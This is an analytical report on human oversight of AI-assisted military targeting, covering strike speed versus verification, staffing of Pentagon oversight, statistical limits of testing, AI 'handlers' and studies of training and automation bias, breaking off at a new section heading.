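A mobile launcher may stop for ten minutes, fire and drive away. If checking the target takes twelve minutes, the missile may kill people, and investigators are unlikely to attribute those deaths to the slow review. Missile defence can leave even less time. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate subcommittee that a planned space-based interceptor might hit a hypersonic missile within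 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. Speed can also protect a force's own crews. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the general in charge of US Air Force special operations credits an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the Iran war.

People working without AI also misidentify targets, sometimes after hours of watching, and more time for review would not necessarily prevent these mistakes. In August 2021 an American team followed a car in Kabul for about eight hours and decided that its driver was an Islamic State attacker. He was an aid worker, and the drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

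Whether speed saves lives in a particular operation depends partly on how common launchers are. Suppose waiting an hour would let analysts remove every false nomination, but each real launcher has a 2% chance of firing on a town during that hour and killing 20 people. Waiting then costs an average of 0.4 lives for each launcher. Suppose too that a mistaken strike on a lorry kills two people. For every 100 nominations that have passed the human check, the result would be:

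| | One vehicle in 10 is a launcher | One vehicle in 100 is a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| False targets | 6 | 41 |
| Expected deaths if the army strikes at once | 12 | 82 |
| Expected deaths if it waits an hour | 38 | 24 |

Striking at once leads to fewer deaths in the first area and many more in the second. A commander can't legally decide by this comparison alone, because the duty to verify applies to every target. Even the argument for striking at once depends on someone knowing how rare launchers are and how often the human check fails.

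Faster reviews also help only if reviews are what delays the strikes. CSIS thinks the pace of strikes in Iran eased after the first day because Central Command was probably saving scarce long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. When the supply of missiles limits the pace, a more careful check may not delay the strikes. There is also time to check most buildings, because they will still be there the next day. More strikes don't necessarily win a war either. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

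### What an approval proves

Armed forces often answer these worries by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Witnesses challenged this answer on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that an approval button doesn't demonstrate human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

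The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes campaigners and researchers but no Pentagon officials. The testimony is therefore a good argument about what an approval can prove, but not evidence of how officers reviewed targets in Iran. An approval looks the same whether the analyst checked the nomination for 230 seconds or for two. To demonstrate control, an army would have to record what each analyst checked, what they could have done instead, and how often they did it.

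Requiring particular checks before an approval is better than setting a minimum review time. The Lemkin Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a twenty-second assessment isn't enough for meaningful control of targeting. That is right for approving a strike beside a village, but twenty seconds is plenty for rejecting something that is obviously a bus. Analysts can reject as quickly as they like, as long as someone checks a sample of the rejections for missed launchers.

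### Too few people to explain the system

The Pentagon has given people AI tools much faster than it has hired specialists in using them responsibly. In September 2026 it offered versions of ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff through its GenAI.mil platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). A senior official said that month that more than 2 million people had used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September, according to Harper.

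In October the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the department puts its principles into practice. Officials had reported 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The division that supports responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April, and that a council meant for sharing problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

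Nobody expected ten people to train the whole department, so most of this work falls to the armed services and other agencies. But some project teams seem to need more help than they are getting. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and four of them said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

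GAO doesn't treat these posts as an obstacle to speed. The department's 2022 plan presents responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people are more willing to use tools they trust.

A commander can't fill posts in Washington, but can leave untrained people out of the time budget. If two of the four launcher analysts have never learned the detector's errors, the shift has 57,600 seconds of qualified review time, enough for about 260 full checks. The two untrained analysts could save the others time by fetching earlier images and looking for radar data, but they shouldn't approve nominations.

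### Secret and proprietary facts

Sometimes the trained person is available but isn't allowed to see all the information. The estimate that one vehicle in 100 is a launcher may come from a secret informant, or the supplier may refuse to show anyone its training images.

People can often share the necessary fact without revealing its source. The analyst needs the estimate, "between one in 20 and one in 200", but doesn't need to know who supplied it. Intelligence agencies do something similar with a "tear line", a mark in a report below which the text is safe to share more widely. A supplier could also confirm that its training data contained no images of snow without handing over any of the images.

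Secrecy makes it harder to show that a source is independent. Suppose a secret report agrees with the detector that there is a launcher at a crossroads. If the report's writer relied on the detector's nomination, the report adds no evidence, but the analyst can't tell whether the writer did. Someone with access to the report has to check and add a line such as "not based on the detector or this image". Without that line, the analyst should not count the report as a second source.

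Secrecy can also hide a system's existence. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI activities left out classified ones, so an official relying on it could not have known what was missing. Commercial secrets are easier to deal with in the contract, but project teams may have to work out the right terms themselves. In a 2026 review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that the agencies it examined were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

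When nobody can release a fact in any form, the commander should treat it as unknown. In the earlier example, where a new area had a 20% chance of being outside the tested conditions, that meant staying out of the area.

### Six ways to close the gap

Raising the detector's trigger score would give the analysts fewer outputs to review. Suppose that at a score of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the detector would find 85% of launchers and wrongly flag 0.5% of other vehicles. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the 5,000 nominations would fall to about 2,300, and the four analysts would have 50 seconds for each instead of 23. About 63% of the nominations would be correct, up from 32%, but the detector would miss 15 launchers in every 100 instead of five. If the analysts instead worked down the original list until the shift ended, they would also miss launchers, without anyone having chosen which ones.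 Whatever the method, no one should strike a vehicle because the analysts ran out of time to reject it.

A commander could narrow the detector's permitted use to open ground in daylight. This would reduce the number of nominations and the number of conditions that analysts have to understand. But launcher crews may work out the limits and move into the trees or wait for dark.

**One option is to move checks to before the operation.** A specialist can spend two hours comparing the whole area with the test conditions and marking the unsuitable parts on a map. Analysts then don't have to spend 15 seconds making that comparison for each nomination, which saves nearly 21 hours over 5,000 nominations. But the map goes out of date when it snows, so it needs an expiry time. This option also requires enough testers. A 2025 order from Hegseth led to large cuts in the civilian staff of the Pentagon's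 operational testing office, and GAO warns that the office will struggle to oversee weapons testing effectively if the shortage continues.

**Requiring a second source** can remove most false identifications. Suppose a radar confirms 90% of real launchers and wrongly confirms 10% of other vehicles, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the detector and the reviewers. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, reviewers pass 146 launchers and 101 other vehicles. The radar would confirm about 131 of those launchers and only 10 of the other vehicles, cutting the false share from 41% to 7%. It would also fail to confirm 15 real launchers, and the army would have to wait for the radar check.

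A bill that three members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would make a version of this compulsory. For five years, US commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The idea is sound, but such a source can still be wrong. An old, manually maintained database would presumably count, and one of those still listed the school in Minab as a military facility.

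The article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI for some of the checking, as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation. This could keep up better than people can. But the second AI would need its own test results, and if its developers trained it on the same images as the detector, it might mistake the same lorries for launchers.

**Raising the level of approval** gives the decision to a senior officer, who can postpone a strike, ask for more evidence or bring in a lawyer, which an analyst may not be able to do. But an officer who spends three minutes on each case can decide only 160 in an eight-hour day, and seniority doesn't help anyone recognise a lorry carrying pipes. This option suits a few dangerous cases, such as strikes near homes, but is close to useless for thousands of routine ones.

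**Not deploying the detector** is the right choice if nobody can establish how it behaves in the area, but it isn't automatically the safe one. Without the detector, the four analysts would have about 11.5 seconds for each of 10,000 vehicles. With it, in tested conditions where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, they could fully check all 293 nominations with almost half the shift left. The army can also withhold the detector from strikes but still use it to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone, where a mistake puts fewer people at risk.

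### Choosing between them

| Situation | First choice | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Too many nominations, and the targets can't move | Wait, and do the full check | Leave unchecked targets off the list |
| Too many nominations, and the targets move | Raise the trigger score and search a smaller area | Strike only those that a second source confirms |
| Only part of the area matches the tested conditions | Use the detector only in that part | Don't use it for strikes |
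| Too few trained analysts | Cut nominations to what the trained ones can check | Use the detector only to guide reconnaissance |
| A secret or proprietary fact could change the decision | Get the conclusion without its source | Assume the unfavourable answer |
| A few cases could do exceptional harm | Require a second source and senior approval | Don't strike |
| An incoming missile leaves only seconds | Test and set the limits beforehand, and train crews on false alarms | Don't leave the system in automatic mode among friendly or civilian aircraft |

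A planner should fill in a table like this before the operation and name the person who will make each change. Once nominations pile up, the easiest response is to check each one a little less, which nobody has to approve.

### Signs that the check has become a formality

Near-total approval is the easiest sign of poor review to spot, but the right approval rate depends on how common launchers are. Reviewers who catch 70% of false nominations and wrongly reject 10% of launchers would approve about 80% of nominations in an area where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, and 49% in an area where one in 100 is. Only about 162 of 500 nominations in the second area would be launchers, so reviewers who approved 490 must have approved at least 328 false ones.

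**Falling review times** may only mean that analysts are getting better. But if the required checks take 220 seconds and the typical approval takes 40, analysts are leaving some of them out. A commander should also look into any of the following:

- The approval rate stays the same when the weather or terrain changes.
- Analysts give the same reason for every approval, word for word.
- Nobody has referred a doubtful case or suspended the search for weeks.
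- Nearly all the rejections come from one analyst.

Leaders can test the human check by planting known false nominations in the queue, with a safeguard that stops any of them from reaching a strike. If analysts approve 14 out of 20 planted pipe lorries, the check is failing, however long they spend on it. Leaders shouldn't set a quota for rejections instead, because analysts could meet it by rejecting nominations at random.

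Someone has to watch these figures. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. For the launcher detector, a named officer could review the figures after every shift, with the authority to cut the number of nominations before the next shift.

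## When test results or a specialist can take the place of understanding

An army that can't teach everyone enough about the launcher detector could rely instead on its test results, or on a specialist who knows the detector well and tells the unit when to trust it. Similarly, patients take drugs that nobody fully understands, and soldiers follow a search dog because its handler trusts it. Both substitutes can work for AI, but test results apply only to conditions like those of the tests, and a commander has to know enough to question the specialist.

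### The case for proven performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use both, because patients got better. But plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

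Some bioethicists therefore want to judge medical AI in much the same way as drugs. If an opaque system detects a disease more accurately than a transparent one, choosing the transparent one leaves more patients undiagnosed. These bioethicists would limit each system to particular tasks, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) makes a similar case for military AI, building on a 2024 paper about explainable AI. Wood argues that trust doesn't require transparency, because soldiers trust each other without being able to inspect each other's minds. A wrong explanation may also reduce trust in a system more than no explanation would, and a convincing one can make an operator ignore a justified doubt.

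The UK Ministry of Defence also puts performance first in paragraph 60 of JSP 936. If existing performance is acceptable, a team may be able to justify a new system by showing that it performs at least as well overall. *Measuring Reliability*, a card in the ethics training tool made with Dstl, sets the performance of the person or system being replaced as the minimum.

A detector and human analysts can have the same overall error rate but harm different people. If analysts make mistakes about all kinds of lorry and the detector mostly about pipe lorries, the detector puts people who deliver pipes at greater risk. The ministry doesn't rely on performance alone either. The same directive recommends designing every model to be interpretable enough for its context and to report its uncertainty.

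### What 300 successful trials can prove

Suppose the developers add a safeguard that should block the detector's nominations whenever an image shows snow. Testers try it on 300 snowy images, and it works every time. This doesn't prove that it never fails. If it failed on 1% of such images, it would have a 99% chance of working on each one, and the chance of 300 successes in a row would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

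A safeguard that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass this test no more than about 5% of the time. Testers describe a pass as evidence, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For longer or shorter tests without a failure, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of this limit.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence | Failures that rate would allow in 10,000 uses |
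|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | Below about 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% | About 1 |

If the safeguard fails once in 300 trials, the testers can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1.6%. To bring that bound back below 1%, they would need about 475 trials in total without a second failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test images are a random sample of those the detector will meet in service. If 290 of the 300 images show deep snow and only ten show melting patches, the ten successes can only support a claim that the failure rate for melting snow is below 26%. If no images show sleet, the test provides no failure rate for sleet. As with the launcher images on the model card, repeated pictures of the same scene add little evidence.

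A system can also do well on a test of the wrong question. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma patients did die less often in the data, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could do without intensive care, it would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma.

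Defenders of opaque systems are right that the network predicted what it was meant to predict, deaths under normal care, and that nobody should have used it to decide who needed that care. But further tests on similar records would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients did well in those records too. Somebody had to notice the pattern and know enough about hospitals to see what caused it.

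An analyst in the middle of a shift doesn't need to scrutinize the launcher detector in the same way, but its developers and testers do. They also have to ask what the score leaves out. Wood gives the example of a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles but never accounts for nearby civilians.

### Enemies, rare failures and reasons

Unlike people who take aspirin, people who use an autonomous weapon face an opponent who is trying to make it fail. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks says that every system has vulnerabilities and that an enemy will try hard to create situations that exploit them. For example, a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Danks thinks explanations are valuable because people need them to judge how a system will act in surprising circumstances.

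If enemy crews learned that the detector misses launchers partly hidden by buildings, they could park every launcher that way. Its 95% success rate in testing would then no longer predict its performance, even though the test was done honestly and the software hasn't changed.

Defenders of testing can answer that explaining each nomination wouldn't prevent this, since the detector makes no nomination when it misses a launcher. A better remedy is to have a team try to fool the detector, and try again as the enemy adapts. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor the environment once a system is in use, as well as to analyse possible attacks. This works well for tricks that the testers think of. They will probably think of more if they know which features the network responds to, so testers, at least, still need some understanding of how it works.

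Even a fair test can miss rare failures. If the detector fails badly on one image in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 random images will include no such case. Defenders of testing reply that testers should search for rare cases instead of relying on chance to find them. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* advises testers to try to make a system misbehave, and warns that if they find no faults, they probably haven't looked hard enough. By that standard, a risk owner who sees 300 flawless trials should ask how difficult they were.

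Looking inside the system is an unreliable alternative, because most of the trained data scientists in Kaur's experiment missed faults that the researchers had planted. For rare failures that do limited harm, the defenders seem to be right. But it would take about three million trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. If a single failure could kill hundreds of people, an army is unlikely to run enough realistic trials and would do better to limit where the system can operate and for how long.

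**Accountability** is harder to settle by testing. A family that asks why the army fired at a lorry is unlikely to accept, as an answer, that the detector's nominations are correct 84% of the time. A doctor can justify a prescription by citing trials, without explaining the chemistry, and the army could similarly explain who tested the detector, who approved its use and what other evidence there was. That is enough if the detector only drew attention to the lorry and separate evidence justified the strike, but not if the nomination was the only evidence, because the commander has a legal duty to verify each target and a good average doesn't verify any particular one.

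Explanations may also improve performance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Other bioethicists note that a diagnosis helps only if the doctor interprets it correctly and the patient accepts it, so patients could benefit more from a slightly less accurate system that people can interpret.

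In a separate article on the reliability of autonomous weapons, Wood argues for judging a weapon together with the institutions and operations around it. This suggests that a fair way to settle the dispute for any particular system is to test the whole team with and without the explanation. However well heatmaps describe the network, the army has reason to put them on analysts' screens only if analysts who have them reject more false nominations than analysts who don't.

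### From deep trust to a handler

The proposal for a specialist grew out of doubts that good performance is enough for highly independent weapons. *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) distinguishes trust that depends on predictability from the deeper trust between people, which depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. In their slides for *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, because they only have to know what it will do. They need thick trust in one another because battles produce situations their training didn't cover, and knowing why a comrade acts helps them predict what that person will do.

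A weapon that chooses its own targets and adapts its plans fits neither description. It is too unpredictable for thin trust and has no human reasons to understand. Roff and Danks concluded that soldiers had no way to develop the trust such a weapon would need under the procurement and training practices of the time. Their slides suggest three remedies, perhaps all necessary:

- a specialised soldier who acts as the weapon's handler, as some soldiers do for military animals;
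- training the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions;
- a new way of developing and buying such weapons, so that everyone understands them and their uses.

The British ethics tool's card on trust, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, summarises the 2018 paper but does not mention a handler. It lists better training, transparent design and continuous evaluation instead.

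The launcher detector only flags vehicles for people to check, so trusting it is much more like trusting a rifle than trusting a comrade. Thin trust is enough where good test results exist. A handler would be most useful near the limits of the tested conditions, such as when light snow starts to fall and somebody has to decide whether to keep using the detector.

Wood's 2024 paper developed the comparison with animals by distinguishing an operator who merely uses a system from one who knows it as a handler knows a dog, including the small signs that something is wrong. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* turns this into a job that covers most of a system's life. Handlers would join while developers were still training the system, learn what data it used and what mistakes it made, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would judge whether conditions suited the system and halt a strike that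 seemed too dangerous. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

Wood acknowledges limits to the comparison. Dogs make mistakes because of fear or excitement, whereas AI fails because of programming errors, poor training data or interference. Other dogs also don't usually repeat one dog's mistake, but every drone in the army could be running the same faulty detector. Handlers may also become too fond of their systems. Wood cites a 2009 news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully asked a repair shop to fix a robot called Scooby-Doo, and another soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

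The proposal's reliance on handlers' "gut feelings" is its least convincing part. Handlers in the field, like analysts, rarely get the quick feedback that taught players what mistakes Marvin made, and a software update can make what they have learned obsolete. Handlers would develop better intuition by trying to break the system during its training, because they would see the results at once. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and accepts that handlers need some technical knowledge, as well as familiarity with the system, to predict its behavior reliably.

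An army could test a handler's intuition by showing the handler 200 new images and asking which ones the detector will get wrong. If the handler does no better than an ordinary analyst with the model card, the unit could use the card instead.

### Selecting, training and consulting a handler

A good handler for the launcher detector would probably be an experienced image analyst who is willing to contradict a senior officer. One of the supplier's engineers would know the software better but have a reason to defend it. The handler could spend several weeks with the developers and testers, then join the unit's exercises before advising on real operations. Each new version of the detector would require another visit.

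Before an operation, the handler would compare the map and forecast with the test conditions and give the commander a short written answer, such as "The system is reliable on the open ground east of the river. We have no evidence that it is reliable in the orchard. Ask me again if it snows." During the operation, analysts would refer strange nominations to the handler.

The commander should give this advice weight only if the handler has a good record, for the same reason that an unreliable reconnaissance report was useless in the earlier example.

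In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that a commander's default should be not to deploy an opaque system. A commander should consider deploying one when making every decision without it would exhaust their capacity for sound judgement. Commanders who lack a minimal understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make shouldn't deploy it. Those who understand a little should restrict where and when it operates. At unit level, the decision should take account of which team members know the system best, and a handler would be the obvious person to ask.

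This is mostly sensible, but Wood and Rebera also argue that commanders who delegate tasks to an opaque system should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, because having more left would mean they had delegated too much. A commander who followed this advice would have little capacity left to deal with a surprise attack, and tired people are often poor judges of how tired they are.

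### Responsible-AI officers in units

A handler would know one system well, whereas a responsible-AI officer makes sure people follow the rules for every system. In Britain, a single senior officer does this job for the whole Army, and so is far removed from the people operating a system on a night shift. The UK Ministry of Defence requires these senior officers to create whatever other roles their organisations need. For large projects and those with significant ethical risk, it recommends at least an ethics manager and an independent check on ethics. The ethics manager can also have another job, such as managing safety or quality, if they are competent and independent enough.

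The directive doesn't specifically require a responsible-AI officer in each unit, but an organisation could appoint them. The officer could check that analysts have the model card for the current version, that untrained staff aren't approving nominations and that the commander's limits are on display. The officer could also report concerns to the senior officer without going through the unit's commander. But an officer who oversees a dozen systems is unlikely to know how the detector behaves in sleet.

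The US Navy already has something closer to a handler, the Robotics Warfare Specialist. According to Soldier Systems Daily, the Navy was the first American service to create a dedicated enlisted workforce for unmanned and autonomous technology. Creating the career field took more than three years, so an army that expects to need handlers should start well before the equipment arrives.

Even a small unit should have different people as handler and responsible-AI officer, rather than combining the jobs to save a post. The officer should be asking whether the handler has become too confident in the detector, and few people can judge that about themselves.

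### What can go wrong with a handler

**A unit that relies on one handler has no backup when that person is unavailable.** Searching day and night takes 168 hours a week, which would need at least five handlers working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or illness. A unit with only one handler should keep the detector well inside the tested conditions whenever that person is asleep.

A handler can also mislead every analyst who asks, for instance if the handler wrongly believes that the detector works in sleet. Adding handlers may not help if they all trained with the same developers and picked up the same belief. If the advice is written down, an outside tester can at least check it against the test results.

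Rank is another problem, because the handler may be a sergeant and the commander a colonel. Wood gives the handler the job of halting a dangerous strike and holds the handler responsible for what the AI does. But if the colonel can order the sergeant to approve a nomination, the sergeant will take the blame for someone else's decision. RUSI, a British defence think tank, regards trust at the level of the whole organisation as the most difficult part of using AI in command, and a handler whose warnings the organisation can ignore is a good example of why.

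A reasonable rule would let the handler suspend use of the detector without asking permission. The commander could overrule the handler only in writing, with a copy to the responsible-AI officer, and would take responsibility for doing so. The handler's authority would cover only the detector, so the commander could still strike a vehicle on other evidence.

The opposite danger is a commander who accepts whatever the handler says. Commanders don't need to know as much as the handler, but they should be able to ask questions such as:

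- How many tests support your advice, and how many were in conditions like tonight's?
- Which version of the detector did you learn on, and is it the one we are using?
- When did it last surprise you?
- What would we see first if you were wrong?

A handler's answers are of little use to a commander who can't tell strong evidence from weak. A handler who says "I've never seen it fail in snow" may have watched 300 trials or only three. Three successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 63%.

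### Which roles can use which substitute

| Role | Can test results replace an explanation? | Can a specialist replace the person's own knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and testers | Only partly. They may never be able to explain every output, but should look for the causes of errors. | No. The specialist learns from them. |
| Integrators | Yes, for the network's inner workings, if they retest the complete system | Yes, for the network, but not for the connections they make |
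| Analysts | Yes, in conditions like those of the tests | Only for doubtful nominations, when the handler can answer in time |
| Commanders | Yes, for how the detector works, but not for whether a particular vehicle is a lawful target | Yes, for technical detail, but not for the tested conditions, the main error rates or the final decision |
| Risk owners | Yes, if an independent team ran the tests | Yes, if the specialist is independent of the supplier and the unit |
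| Public and legislators | Yes, if an independent body confirms the results | Yes, if an overseer can see the secret evidence and publish a verdict |

For an analyst, test results are usually a better substitute for understanding than asking the handler, because they are available on every shift and don't depend on anyone's memory. A commander with time to plan should use both, and ask the handler about conditions the tests didn't cover. If the handler hasn't seen those conditions either, the commander has no good reason to trust the detector in them and should decide on other evidence.

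## Training people, testing them and keeping their knowledge current

Analysts and commanders have to learn some things about the launcher detector themselves, even with good test results and a handler to ask. Much of the military training available in 2026 covers AI in general, and existing studies offer little evidence that this alone teaches people to catch a particular system's mistakes. An army also has to check what its people have learned, and check again when the detector changes.

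### Training by role

In a law for the 2020 financial year, the US Congress asked for a strategy to teach service members the basics of AI, from coding and neural networks to the technology's biases and weaknesses. The Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy*, delivered in September 2020, also covered civilian staff and every career field. The department sorted people into six groups with similar training needs, according to whether they would lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate or employ AI.

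The department wanted to deliver AI faster, so it gave priority for training to senior leaders and to the product managers and developers in project teams. Its first pilot course was for 84 people who write requirements and buy equipment. People who would only use AI had to wait until they received a system, and would then learn its strengths and limitations. This timing would suit the launcher analysts, who could practise on the detector itself.

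By 2026 some of the largest American training efforts were much more general. Every Marine must complete a 45-minute online course on AI by 31 December, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). A spokesman said the course promotes awareness rather than technical expertise, and more advanced courses were in development. The Marines had adopted the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform as their official chatbot in about January, so a Marine could use it for most of a year before taking the course.

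*Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) describes a more specialised effort, a 180-day pilot that places AI experts inside operational units. In another, the Pentagon made AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for its cybersecurity staff in November (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

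This training often aims to get more people to use AI. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, the Marines' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, says training drives adoption and should make staff comfortable with the technology. That is reasonable for people who avoid a useful tool, but an analyst can be comfortable with the detector and still accept every pipe lorry it flags.

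The UK Ministry of Defence sets a more demanding aim in JSP 936. Under paragraph 129, training should help both users and the people who decide whether to use a system understand how it behaves and adjust their trust to the conditions. The ministry considers it essential to cover many scenarios, including unusual ones that strain the team and force it back to older ways of working. For the launcher analysts, that would mean practising both with and without the detector.

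The ministry is less firm about how to meet these needs, recommending only that teams consider them when they plan training (130) and analyse what competence each role requires (184). It makes leaders at every level responsible for keeping their staff competent (183). An organisation that lacks the expertise to train and supervise its own people must bring in outside help (186).

The ministry had no competency profiles for AI-specific roles in 2024, but it pointed out that most of the roles already existed and might only need reassessing. Even so, a supervisor who must oversee a new analyst "until sufficient competence is acquired" needs a way to tell when the analyst is competent. For the launcher detector, a team could start from the knowledge it has already listed for each role.

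### The Navy trainees

A Carnegie Mellon University course for the US Navy shows that it can be hard to tell whether training has worked. The course trains robotics warfare specialists, whose job involves working with AI but not building it. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) studied two groups of 13 trainees, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Over six weeks, the trainees worked with robots and completed six AI modules on topics such as data quality, computer vision and troubleshooting.

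Scores on a general test of AI literacy did not rise significantly in either group (the *p*-values were 0.165 and 0.28, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). The trainees improved on short quizzes about each module, but they had seen the same questions before the module started. The paper gives both 12 and 3 as the number of people in the first group who took the final test. If 3 is correct, that group's result means very little.

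The test was part of the problem. The researchers had adapted it from one for university students, and some questions had little to do with the trainees' work, such as whether natural language processing is a branch of AI. Others were out of date, including one that assumed people were better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. For the second group, the researchers replaced 17 of the 30 questions with 13 new ones, but scores still didn't rise significantly. After the course, the trainees did significantly worse on questions about data, possibly because it had taught them to work with data without stressing the terminology.

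The second group then competed against five early-career intelligence specialists. One part of the competition consisted of multiple-choice questions about naval scenarios. In one scenario, a model predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". Competitors had to work out that inconsistent labels could stop the model from learning useful patterns.

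The researchers compared scores on the general test and the scenario questions with performance on three practical tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relationship:

| Practical task | Correlation with the general test | Correlation with the scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to recognise objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |
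| Collecting and organising images | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The scenario questions were the better predictor for two tasks, and the general test was better for the third. Bogart and colleagues write that the general test better predicted the written explanations, which is inconsistent with their figures.

These correlations come from only ten people, too few to establish which test is better. In a group that small, a measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The study also can't show whether the course improved people's answers to the scenario questions, because they answered those only after the training.

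Scenarios still have the advantage of asking people to make the kind of decision they will face at work. The researchers had AI experts, but no naval experts, write their scenarios. An army should have an experienced image analyst help write questions about the launcher detector, since an AI expert may not know what a half-hidden launcher looks like.

### Does knowing about AI help?

People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than people who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on what they knew, had heard and had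 used.

The chance that people changed their answer after advice from AI was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

That may be right, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so some people who changed their answers were correcting themselves. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the study included very few experts. The researchers also didn't train anyone, so they couldn't show that learning about AI moves people along this curve.

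In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the figures were about 8% and 18% after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

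The cadets knew more about AI, but a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. AI training may therefore not explain the difference. The cadets had also done much better than the public in the practice rounds (77% correct, against 52%), and they took part three years later.

Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with any AI advice. They counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as rejecting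 correct advice.

### Doctors with faulty advice

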